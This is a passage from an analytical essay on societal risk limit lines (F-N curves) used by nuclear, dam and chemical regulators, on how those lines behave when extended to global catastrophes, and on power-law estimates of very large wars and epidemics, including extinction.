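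The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) turned this into a target for the total risk of accidents that kill 100 or more people. ONR sets its basic safety level at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 per site. At 100 deaths, this is ten times stricter than the British industrial line of slope −1. If a site's yearly chance is below 1 in 10 million, inspectors need not seek further improvements.

The inquiry's figure applied to accidents causing "one hundred to several hundred" deaths, but ONR applies it to accidents causing "100 or more", so an accident with 100,000 deaths now has the same limit as one with 100. ONR intended the target as a rough stand-in for the wider effects of a major accident, including environmental damage and cleanup costs, and as a guide to whether a site needs more detailed analysis. One number may be enough for those purposes, but it cannot be used to rank large accidents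 by size.

ONR's limit also depends on how analysts count deaths, most of which would be cancers predicted from very small radiation doses to very large populations. ONR tells analysts to count only people in the United Kingdom, and only for the first 100 years. An accident that would eventually kill 80 people in Britain and 400 in neighbouring countries therefore falls below the threshold. This may be reasonable for a national regulator, especially as ONR considers it wrong to add up trivial doses over long periods. But a limit on global events would have to count deaths in every country, so nobody could simply extend ONR's figures to that scale.

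ONR deals with the worst accidents mainly through engineering analysis. Analysts assume that a severe accident has begun and ask how operators could control it, and they must not dismiss a scenario just because its frequency is low. Hong Kong's highest court took a similar position in the fuel depot case. In its July 2026 draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR also expects operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" large or early releases of radioactive material, meaning that such a release is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The draft principle sets no frequency for "extremely unlikely".

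The draft keeps both numbers for 100 or more deaths. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The numbers could still change, because ONR intends to update the framework after a government expert panel reports on the tolerability of nuclear risk (ONR, 2026).

### Dams

HSE warned that its industrial criterion might not suit burst dams, and dam engineers have developed their own criteria. A factory owner can store less chlorine or move the tank, but a dam that supplies a city often has to stand upstream of it, and its owner can't reduce the possible deaths much without giving up part of the reservoir.

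Dams have killed thousands of people more than once. In 1963 water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people. HSE called it the worst accident in Western Europe since the Second World War. In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over Henan province in China and dropped more than a metre of rain in three days. Water overtopped the Banqiao dam, which was designed for a flood expected once in 1,000 years, and the dam collapsed during the night. About 60 other dams failed in the same storm. The official count is about 26,000 drowned, and estimates that include later deaths from hunger and disease reach 170,000 or more.

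One storm destroyed Banqiao and dozens of other dams, so neither an F-N curve for Banqiao alone nor the sum of separate curves for all the dams would have shown the full danger. Suppose that 60 dams could each kill 500 people once in 10,000 years. If they fail independently, the region should expect an accident with 500 deaths about once in 170 years, and one with 30,000 deaths practically never. If they can only fail together, in the same storm, the region should expect an accident with 30,000 deaths once in 10,000 years, and none with only 500. The expected deaths are 3 a year in both cases, and a limit for individual dams can't distinguish between them.

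**Australia.** The Australian National Committee on Large Dams publishes a limit line for new dams that falls with a slope of −1 until it reaches 1 in a million a year at 100 deaths, then stays horizontal. The line for existing dams has the same shape but is ten times higher. The lines go flat because designers cannot demonstrate lower failure rates. To do so, they would need to know the worst storms and earthquakes over millions of years and any hidden weakness in the foundations.

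A new dam that could kill 10,000 people therefore has the same frequency limit as one that could kill 100. At that limit, the first dam's expected deaths are 0.01 a year, a hundred times the second's. The flat part of the line has no effect, because an F-N curve can't rise as the number of deaths increases, so any dam that meets the limit at 100 deaths also meets it at 10,000.

The committee is right to distrust very small failure probabilities. The reactor shutdown estimates showed how much experts can disagree about such figures. But engineers' inability to prove that a dam is safer doesn't mean the public should accept the risk. If 10,000 deaths ought to be a hundred times rarer than 100 deaths, and nobody can show that a dam above a city would be that safe, one possible conclusion is that nobody should build it. Hong Kong's officials reason this way about gas stores. The case for a floor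 is stronger for existing dams, because people already depend on them for water and power and they would be expensive to remove.

*Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, a paper in a journal on hydropower and dams, reports that F-N charts are the most widely used criteria where authorities explicitly consider risk in dam safety. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams across the western states, instead chose an f-N chart, which plots the frequency (f) of a particular failure against the number of deaths expected from it. This chart does not add up the frequencies from the largest event down.

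Suppose a dam fails once in 50,000 years. In 99 of 100 failures, people receive a warning and 20 die. In the remaining one, the dam fails at night without warning and 2,000 die. On an f-N chart, the dam can appear as a single point at 1 in 50,000 a year and an average of about 40 deaths. An F-N curve shows the night-time disaster separately, at 1 in 5 million a year.

The average is less misleading than it looks, because Reclamation's main guideline for loss of life limits expected deaths to 0.001 a year. This dam meets it, with 0.0008. The guideline also limits large events, because every event counted in F(N) kills at least N people, so N × F(N) cannexceed the expected deaths per year. Under the guideline, events with 1,000 or more deaths can therefore happen at most once in a million years on average, and events with 10,000 or more at most once in 10 million. The limit keeps tightening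 above 1,000 deaths without a separate line for larger events. Applying it still requires estimating such small frequencies, and that difficulty led the Australians to stop at 1 in a million.

The US Army Corps of Engineers uses an F-N chart with a line that reaches 1 in a million a year at 1,000 deaths. If a dam could kill more than 1,000 people, but at a lower frequency, the Corps calls for a careful review of each case instead of relying on the line. Reviewers can ask how good the evidence is, whether the warning system would work at night and what benefits the dam provides. But two groups of reviewers may reach different decisions about similar dams, and the public has no fixed standard to hold them to.

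### Four ways to end a limit

An event that would kill a million people is far outside the purpose of all these rules. Applied literally, they would give very different results. The table takes a site whose only possible accident is that event:

| How the limit ends | Example | Result for a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical cut-off | Hong Kong's hazardous sites, at 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable if more frequent than 1 in a billion a year, the same as for 1,001 deaths |
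| Frequency floor | Australia's new dams, at 1 in a million a year | Within the limit up to 1 in a million a year, or one expected death a year |
| Limit that just stops | Britain's nuclear target, at 100 deaths | Within the limit up to 1 in 100,000 a year, or ten expected deaths a year |
| Special review | US Army Corps dams, above 1,000 deaths and below 1 in a million a year | No fixed answer, because officials judge each case |

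## What happens if the limit lines are drawn further?

The formula for a sloping limit line gives a frequency for any number of deaths, up to all 8 billion people alive. An official who wanted a limit for million-death events could therefore ignore the cut-offs and floors and extend the line.

### The extended lines

No regulator has published limits at this scale. The figures below are a new calculation, which puts larger numbers into the British line of slope −1 (0.01/N) and the Dutch line of slope −2 (0.001/N²):

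| Deaths, N or more | British line, slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10²¹ |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion (1.25 × 10⁻¹²) | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² (1.6 × 10⁻²³) |

The British line would allow the death of all 8 billion people once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch line is 10,000 times stricter than the British one at 1,000 deaths and 80 billion times stricter at 8 billion.

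The effect of a small change in slope also grows as the line is extended. The British anchor point is at 50 deaths. If HSE's guidance had used a slope of −1.1 instead of −1, the limit at 1,000 deaths would be about a third stricter, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in a typical risk estimate. At 8 billion deaths, which is 160 million times the anchor point, the limit would be nearly seven times stricter.

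The Dutch line meets the assessors' floor of 1 in a billion a year at 1,000 deaths, which is also Hong Kong's cut-off, so extending the line beyond that point requires removing the floor. The British line wouldn't reach 1 in a billion until 10 million deaths.

### How many deaths an extended line permits

A hazard with only one possible accident has 0.01 expected deaths a year at the British limit, even if that accident would kill everyone.

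A hazard that can produce events of every size may have more. If its curve touches a line of slope −1 at every whole number of deaths, its expected deaths are C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), where C is the frequency allowed for one death or more. For a slope of −2, the terms are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The totals depend on where the line ends:

| Line ends at | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 7.5C | 1.6C |
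| 1 million deaths | 14.4C | 1.6C |
| 8 billion deaths | 23.4C | 1.6C |

At a slope of −1, each tenfold extension adds about 2.3C to the permitted total, because the events are ten times larger and ten times rarer. Replacing a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths with a British line extended to 8 billion would raise that total from 0.075 to 0.234 expected deaths a year. At a slope of −2, extending the line from 1,000 to 8 billion deaths adds only about a thousandth of C. Any slope steeper than −1 keeps the total below a fixed limit, which is about 2.6C at a slope of −1.5.

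An official might instead drop the line and rely on a limit for individual risk. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, which TU Delft used in its flood example, would allow the same yearly chance of human extinction. That is about a 1 in 1,000 chance in any century, and 80,000 expected deaths a year. Even HSE's threshold for a very low individual risk, 1 in a million a year, would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year.

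The extended British line has the opposite result. It would limit each person's chance of dying in the event to 1 in 800 billion a year, which is 1/800,000 of HSE's threshold for a very low risk. People would have far more protection from a global catastrophe than from a nearby chemical plant. There may be good reasons for that, since the end of humanity would be a greater loss than 8 billion separate deaths. But the limit is so strict partly because the calculation allows the whole world only as much risk as one factory.

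### One factory or the whole world

HSE wrote its criterion for "a single major industrial activity". This can mean all of one company's chemical units on a site, a cross-country pipeline, or an entire railway line that carries dangerous goods. A 5-kilometre pipeline therefore gets the same limit as a 500-kilometre one.

The Dutch limit for transporting dangerous goods applied to each kilometre instead, at 0.01/N². In *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) compared two 25-kilometre routes. Every kilometre of the first is exactly at the limit. One kilometre of the second has five times the permitted risk, and the rest carry very little. Only the second route breaks the limit, although its total risk is about a fifth of the first's.

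Companies can also exploit the choice of unit by splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities, each with its own limit line. Jongejan notes that the Dutch rules once made this difficult, because the new firms would count as each other's neighbours and would probably breach the individual risk limit. The government dropped that provision in 2004.

For a global event, the unit can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Imagine a country with 1,000 plants, each exactly at the British limit, in a world with 120 times that country's population and the same density of plants:

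| Who is at the limit | Combined line | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant | 0.01/N | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 800 billion |
| One country, 1,000 plants | 10/N | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 million |
| The world, 120,000 plants | 1,200/N | 1 in 830 | 1 in 6.7 million |

All three rows apply the same British standard. An official setting a single limit for the world could start from any of them, and the results differ by a factor of 120,000. No chemical plant could kill a million people, so the last two columns only show what would follow if someone applied the combined line to other hazards.

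Giving each factory its own limit line does little harm, because a family living beside one chlorine tank is usually out of reach of the others. The sources of a global event all threaten the same 8 billion people, and each new source adds to everyone's risk, so they need to share one limit on their combined risk.

Suppose governments agree on a worldwide limit of 0.01/N, which allows events with a million or more deaths at most once in 100 million years. Suppose also that an accident at any of 500 sites in 40 countries could start such an event. If the limit were divided equally among the sites, each could cause one at most once in 50 billion years. If the full limit applied to each site separately, the world could expect one every 200,000 years, with five expected deaths a year.

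One problem with equal shares is that opening another 500 sites halves the limit for each existing site, even though nothing there has changed. Governments could instead divide the allowance by country. A country with one site could then allow it a risk of 1 in 4 billion a year, while a country with 100 sites would have to hold each to 1 in 400 billion.

Jongejan proposed a way to divide a national risk allowance within the Netherlands. He began with a national limit line for transporting dangerous goods by road, 1.5/N², which just touched the estimated national risk. He then gave each of six hypothetical routes a share based on the tonnage of gas and chlorine it carried, weighted by how dangerous each substance is. The busiest route carried 36 per cent of the weighted total, so its line was 0.54/N².

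He thought the shares should ideally depend on the cost of reducing the risk on each route, but that this would be too complicated. He admitted that his simpler method lacked scientific rigour and hoped it would start a debate. The method also needs a government that owns the allowance and can count the tonnage, and no such government exists at the global level.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

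Even with the unit settled, checking whether an F-N curve stays below a limit line may be a faulty test. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that using limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements.

The first fault comes from judging a whole curve by its worst point. To apply a limit line, an analyst divides the curve's frequency by the line's frequency at every number of deaths, and the hazard fails if the largest result is above 1.

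A plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people once in 9,000 years would fail the British limit of once in 10,000 years, with 0.011 expected deaths a year. Høj's plant, with accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, passes with 0.075, about seven times as many. If the limit line ran to 8 billion deaths, a hazard could pass with 21 times the expected deaths of the plant that failed.

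The more serious criticism of limit lines is that they are inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023) explain this in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* with two systems and the line F = 1/N. On average, one system has an accident with 10 deaths every 10 years and the other has an accident with 100 deaths every 100 years, so both are exactly at the limit.

If one owner takes over both systems and their limits are added, the combined limit is 2/N. The combined system should be just tolerable if each half is, yet it uses at most 55 per cent of that limit. Accidents with 10 or more deaths have a frequency of 0.11 a year against a limit of 0.2, and those with 100 or more have 0.01 against 0.02. The owner could let both kinds of accident become 80 per cent more frequent and still meet the limit, which would raise expected deaths from 2 to 3.6 a year.

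If the regulator applied the original line to the merged company instead of adding the allowances, the company would fail, because 0.11 is more than the 0.1 allowed for 10 deaths. The accidents are the same in either case. Jongejan mentions the same difficulty with two airlines, where moving some activities from one to the other could change the result.

Jongejan also argues that limit lines mishandle trade-offs between accidents of different sizes. Suppose an official finds a plant just acceptable when it kills 10 people once in 100 years and 100 people once in 10,000 years, and draws the limit line along that plant's F-N curve. If engineers then eliminate the larger accident, the plant becomes safer, so the official should be willing to accept the smaller one somewhat more often. If the official measures harm by the square of the deaths, the two accidents were equally important, and the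 smaller one could become twice as frequent without making the plant worse than it originally was. The line allows an increase of only 1 per cent, which would be right only if an accident with 100 deaths were no worse than one with 10.

Evans and Verlander's alternative is to minimise expected disutility, or average harm. An analyst gives every size of accident a harm score, multiplies it by the frequency of accidents of exactly that size, and adds up the results:

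expected disutility = sum of f(n) × u(n)

Here f(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths and u(n) is the harm score. The total is expected deaths if u(n) = n, while u(n) = n² gives large accidents extra weight. With either score, the total for two systems together is the sum of their separate totals, so combining them cannot change the verdict. With u(n) = n, Evans and Høj's two systems score 1 each when separate and 2 when combined.

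This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to choose the harm score, and that choice matters enormously for global events. At the British limit, an accident that kills 1,000 people and an event that kills everyone have the same expected deaths, 0.01 a year. If deaths are squared, the first scores 10 and the second 80 million. People choosing between n and n² for chemical plants would not have had that difference in mind.

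The frequencies are a problem too. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, points out that the F-N curve itself is usually very uncertain. He proposed replacing the usual harm score with one that has a second parameter to account for this uncertainty.

### Why regulators keep the lines

HSE describes the F-N method as "not without its drawbacks" but helpful "in the absence of much else", and calls its criteria guidelines to interpret with common sense. Jongejan doubts that anyone will derive limit lines from a theory of rational choice. He still considers them practical tools for roughly balancing safety against other interests, since lines that are too strict waste money and lines that are too lax allow disasters too often.

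*Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996) describes models of societal risk as ways to structure how the potential social costs of a decision are distributed, including the cost of safety measures and of land left unused. If that is the purpose, a limit line has to help officials decide where homes and factories can go, even if it doesn't measure harm precisely.

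*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) is more critical of limit lines. It describes regulators who first discard every option that breaches the line and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. A test with little theory behind it can therefore eliminate an option that a cost-benefit analysis would favour, before anyone has calculated its benefits.

Two hazards that only just pass an extended line of slope −1 can differ in expected deaths by a factor of 23, which is less than the factor of 50 between published estimates for the failure of an ordinary fuel tank. A rough line could still identify a hazard that was thousands of times too frequent. Evans and Verlander's objection therefore does not rule out an extended line as a first check, though the choice of unit can cause much larger errors.

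The appeal to common sense is harder to extend. Chemical plant inspectors see many similar sites and learn from accidents when a judgement was wrong. Nobody has comparable experience of hazards that could kill a million people.

### Should large accidents count for more than their deaths?

The slope has the greatest influence on an extended limit, and people have long argued about how steep it should be. Jongejan reports that one of the main justifications for a slope steeper than −1 is that larger accidents do harm beyond the individual deaths, because they increasingly damage a community's ability to function. A town that loses half its people, unlike one that loses ten, may also lose its doctors, employers and local government.

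The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar reasoning to a whole country in an example that Rheinberger and Treich discuss. One problem has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200. All three have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would address the 200 million problem first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, but he feared that governments would often put it last.

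The first argument against a steep slope is that the extra weight grows very quickly with the number of deaths. If the weighting that Høj criticised in a slope of −2 were extended to 8 billion deaths, it would add about 4.5 × 10²⁶ Swiss francs to the cost of the event, or more than 4 trillion years of the world's economic output. The American judge Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction at $336 quadrillion by valuing each of 12 billion future people at $28 million, a figure he deliberately set high to reflect the horror of extinction. The slope of −2 gives a figure more than a billion times larger than Posner's.

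Regulators have often justified the extra weight by saying that the public is especially averse to large accidents. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, objected that nobody had shown that ordinary people want officials to give large accidents extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich later listed 19 results from surveys and experiments in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people leaned towards accepting the risk of a large accident rather than many small ones. Three showed the opposite preference and three were mixed.

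In one of the surveys, of 222 people about the London Underground, only 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. By contrast, 22 senior French officials were strongly averse to large accidents, perhaps because they were responsible for local safety. A study of nuclear and fossil-fuel power also found aversion to large accidents, which suggests that the type of hazard matters as well as the number of deaths.

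These results are a reason to doubt the claim about public opinion, but they are weak evidence about what the slope should be. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Wording could also reverse the answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 per cent chose a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same expected result. When the researchers described the same programme as 400 certain deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Other experiments suggest that people have trouble feeling the difference between large numbers of deaths. If so, a preference for preventing small accidents may come from that difficulty rather than from a considered view.

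Fairness complicates the matter further. Rheinberger and Treich describe three versions of a coin toss involving two people. In the first, both live or both die. In the second, the coin decides which of them dies. In the third, the same person dies however the coin lands. Each version has one expected death. Someone averse to large accidents likes the first version least but has no preference between the other two, because each kills exactly one person. An F-N chart can't distinguish the second version from the third either, because it doesn't show who dies.

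Sometimes people would even prefer to face a risk together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or apart, but if they fly together, it is very unlikely that any of them will be left to grieve. The American president and vice-president, however, travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. Both choices depend on what the survivors would lose. If everyone died, there would be no survivors to grieve, but also nobody to rebuild, and a slope chosen for chemical explosions does not account for either effect.

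An exponent based on public preferences would not solve this problem. In Rheinberger's experiment on road accidents, the estimated exponent in the harm score was 0.84, whereas an exponent of 1 would count every death equally. The accidents in that experiment involved only a few deaths. With an exponent of 0.84, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 330 separate deaths, and the death of all 8 billion people would count as about 210 million.

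## Can past wars and epidemics show how often far larger ones occur?

To apply a limit line to a hazard, we have to compare it with the hazard's own F-N curve. There are few events with millions of deaths to draw that curve from, and none with billions. Wars and epidemics offer the best data for estimating it, because both have killed tens of millions of people and historians have long recorded their death tolls. Researchers fit a mathematical curve to the known events and extend it to larger ones.

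### Power-law tails

On an F-N chart, the larger wars and epidemics lie roughly along a straight line. A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law:

F(N) = F(M) × (M/N)^α

M is the number of deaths at which the straight part begins, and α is the tail exponent. The formula has the same shape as a limit line, but here α describes the hazard, so researchers have to estimate it. If α is 0.5, events with ten times the deaths are only about three times rarer.

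Small differences in α matter a great deal over long distances. Suppose that a power law holds from 1,000 deaths upwards and that no event can kill more than 8 billion people:

| Tail exponent | How much rarer 1 billion deaths are than 1,000 | Average deaths per event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | 5.7 million |
| 0.7 | 16,000 times | 390,000 |
| 1 | 1 million times | 17,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 billion times | 3,000 |

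A few dozen events are rarely enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.7, but the frequencies these exponents give for a billion deaths differ by a factor of 16.

Without the cap of 8 billion, the last column would be infinite in the first three rows. The average is again the area under the curve. Each tenfold step to the right covers a range ten times wider, while the height of the curve falls by a factor of 10^α. At an exponent of 0.5, each step adds about three times as much area as the one before, so the total grows without limit. At exactly 1, every step adds the same area, so the total still grows without limit. Above 1, each step adds less area than the one before, and the average is finite.

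No disaster can kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite. But at low exponents it depends mainly on this cap and on events that nobody has seen. In the first row of the table, events with more than 100 million deaths account for 94 per cent of the average. A century without such an event would make the hazard look far milder than it is.

If a hazard's exponent is below 1, its curve is flatter than even the British limit line, so a curve that starts below the line must eventually cross it unless it bends or ends first. For example, a hazard with an exponent of 0.5 could be 100 times below the British line at 1,000 deaths and ten times above it at a billion.

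### Wars

Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-20th century that wars break out at random at a steady rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The records, which come from the Correlates of War project, exclude civil wars and count only deaths in battle, so they leave out civilians.

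The data supported both claims. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and a power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Clauset reports an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 for the chance of a war of exactly a given size. Subtracting 1 gives the tail exponent, 0.53, for the chance of a war at least that large. Using this model, Clauset estimates a 43 per cent chance in any century of at least one war as large as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle, and an average of about one such war every 161 years.

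That estimate is for a size of war that has already happened, but Clauset also estimated the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths in a Nautilus interview, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*. He put the median wait at 1,339 years, with a 5 per cent chance that it would be under 400 years and a 95 per cent chance that it would be under about 11,000. The range is wide even if the model is right, because wars begin at random and the exponent is uncertain. The average gap between such wars is about 800 years at one end of Clauset's margin for the exponent and about 4,400 years at the other.

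Clauset warned against using the billion-death figure as a prediction. He calculated it to see what would follow if the statistics of war never changed, and concluded that they must have changed at some point, since a wait of that length covers much of human history and no such war has happened. (Until about 1800 there weren't a billion people alive to kill.)

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts over 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They counted civilians as well as soldiers, and included civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they report a shape parameter (1 divided by the tail exponent) of about 1.5, which gives a tail exponent of about 0.67.

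An exponent that low implies an infinite average, so Cirillo and Taleb capped deaths at the world's population, then 7.2 billion. They rescaled the death counts so that the cap moved to infinity. This barely changes the figures for known wars. The 73 million deaths they count for the Second World War become 73.4 million, but 7 billion deaths would become nearly 26 billion. They fitted a curve with a power-law tail to the rescaled figures, then converted the result back to real deaths. The average for large conflicts came to 36.9 million deaths, in terms of today's population, about twice the average of the conflicts in the record. With a cap of 9 billion, the average rose to 40.4 million.

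"In terms of today's population" covers an assumption that changes the results considerably. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, when the world had about 240 million. Scaled up to 7.2 billion people, that becomes about 390 million deaths. The scaling makes very large conflicts look much more frequent:

| Deaths, N or more | Average gap, deaths as recorded | Average gap, deaths scaled to 2015 population |
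|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34 years | 13 years |
| 5 million | 93 years | 35 years |
| 10 million | 133 years | 52 years |
| 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

Clauset objects to this kind of scaling because it assumes that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. He has a point, but unscaled figures ignore population size entirely. A war that killed a tenth of humanity in the year 800 would count as about 24 million deaths, a third of the toll of the Second World War, even though the Second World War killed only about 3 per cent of the people then alive.

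Old death tolls are also unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 million to 36 million, and historians group separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, which can turn many wars into one huge one. Cirillo and Taleb removed conflicts at random and varied the death tolls thousands of times. The exponent of the fitted power law stayed below 1 in more than 99 per cent of their trials, so the low exponent doesn't depend on a few doubtful numbers. But because every trial fitted a power law, the trials could not show whether that was the right curve to use.

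Researchers also disagree about whether war has become less common since 1945. Clauset counts 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. When he simulated histories in which nothing changed, most contained a calm period at least as long as the recent one. He estimates that the present calm would have to last about another century before anyone could identify a real change from the numbers alone. A statistics blog post from the University of Oslo draws partly different conclusions from the same battle deaths. Even if the change is real, it has roughly halved the frequency of large wars, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how often a war would kill a billion people.

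These estimates are good enough to compare with the extended limit lines. At 16.6 million deaths, the British line of slope −1 allows one event in 1.7 billion years. Clauset's estimate of the frequency of wars that size is about 10 million times higher. Even the laxest of the extended lines, the combined limit for a world with 120,000 chemical plants, would allow one such event in 14,000 years, and war exceeds it by a factor of 86. No reasonable choice of exponent would bring war within these limits. The exponent does matter for deciding how much of the effort against war should go into preventing one far larger than any so far.

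### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their method to 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. About 25 of these killed more than 200,000 people, and for this group they estimated a tail exponent of 0.62. With deaths capped at the world's population, epidemics above 200,000 deaths would kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million for those in the record. They concluded that pandemics pose a potentially existential risk, and that officials should not use average outcomes to plan for them, although they might do so for car accidents.

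The exponent is estimated from few events, and its standard error is large. One standard error either way gives exponents from about 0.47 to 0.91. If a pure power law held from 200,000 deaths to a billion, these two exponents would give frequencies at a billion deaths that differ by a factor of about 40.

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and disputed that they follow a power law. He compared the power law with a log-normal curve, which results when the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. On an F-N chart, a log-normal curve bends gradually downwards, but if its spread is wide enough, a short stretch looks straight.

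Corral's power law begins at about 33,000 deaths and has an exponent of 0.34. His log-normal curve covers the whole range from 1,000 deaths and fits at least as well. Extending both gives these shares of all epidemics with 1,000 or more deaths:

| Deaths, N or more | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 12 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 58 | 1 in 390 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 120 | 1 in 2,800 |

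The power-law and log-normal curves nearly agree at 10 million deaths, where there are data, but differ by a factor of 7 at a billion and 24 at 8 billion. The list has about one epidemic every ten years from 1485 to 2000. At that rate, an epidemic large enough to kill everyone would occur about once in 1,200 years under the power law and about once in 28,000 years under the log-normal.

Both figures look far too high, and gaps in the list may be part of the reason. The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. For Spain alone, Corral easily found ten missing epidemics that had killed more than 10,000 people. Small epidemics are the most likely to go unrecorded, and without them the curve looks flatter than it should, which raises every extrapolated frequency. Removing more epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did to test their result, can't correct for this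 bias.

The exponent also rose with the starting point, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 for the very largest. A true power law would give the same exponent from any starting point, apart from chance variation, whereas a log-normal curve would give a rising one. Corral found that a power law adequately described the 21 largest epidemics. But when he generated artificial epidemics from a log-normal curve, the largest of them usually looked like a power law too.

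COVID-19 had killed about a million people when Corral first submitted the paper, and he used it to show how estimates of the final death toll depend on the method. The 18 past epidemics that reached a million deaths killed 21 million people on average. The log-normal curve gave an expected toll of 109 million, and the uncapped power law gave an infinite one. Corral called this a mathematical exercise, and it shows that the choice of curve can matter more than the data. Even the log-normal curve implies a serious risk of enormous epidemics.

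*Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) returns to the puzzle of the infinite average. It uses epidemics as its working example but leaves open which curve fits them best.

Other records give very different exponents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) uses a list of 1,368 epidemics since 1900, most of them far smaller than those on the historical lists. The tail exponent is about 1.05 for epidemics from 1960 to 2015 with more than 300 deaths. At that exponent, an epidemic with a billion deaths would be about 2 million times rarer than one with 1,000, compared with about 110 times rarer at Corral's exponent of 0.34. Modern medicine and better records of small outbreaks may each account for some of the difference.

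Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, instead measured epidemics by intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They chose this measure partly because it avoids assumptions about what happens as total deaths approach the number of people alive. They listed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 but had death tolls for only 182. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end.

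The tail exponent for intensity was 0.71, close to Cirillo and Taleb's figure for total deaths. The agreement means little, because a disease that kills slowly for 20 years can have a high death toll and a low intensity.

Marani and colleagues assumed that the shape of the curve stays the same while the number of new epidemics changes. That number varied ninefold over their period, so the estimated risk varied too. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 5.7 of every 1,000 people per year. At the rate of new epidemics when it struck, the model estimates an average gap of 91 years between epidemics of that intensity. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, the gap is 400 years. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the gap would fall to 127 years.

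These figures stay within the range of the data. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolate far beyond it. They estimate that a pandemic killing most of the world's population now recurs in less than 12,000 years on average, if a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. No known epidemic has killed such a large share of people. The Black Death, the largest in Corral's data, killed about 35 per cent of the people then alive. The estimate therefore depends on the curve staying straight in a range where there are no data to check it.

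### Extending the curve to extinction

Extinction raises a further difficulty, because an analyst must decide what happens to the curve as deaths approach the whole population. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson showed how much depends on this decision. He took a tail exponent of 0.41 for war deaths from earlier research and extended the power law in two ways.

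With a hard cut-off, any event strong enough to kill 8 billion people under the power law kills everyone. Hanson's figures then give a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year.

With a soft cut-off, some people are much harder to kill than others, because they live in remote places, have stored food or are simply stronger. Hanson used this formula:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

S is the number of deaths the power law would give, T is the total population and D is the number who actually die. If S equals T, half the population dies. If S is ten times T, 91 per cent die, and if it is a hundred times T, 99 per cent die. Each further tenfold increase in S leaves about a tenth as many survivors.

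Hanson assumed that humanity would need 100 survivors living close together, since groups of about 70 people seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. Fewer than 100 of 8 billion people would be left only if S were more than about 80 million times the population. The chance of such an event came to 1 in 500,000 a year, 500 times lower than with the hard cut-off.

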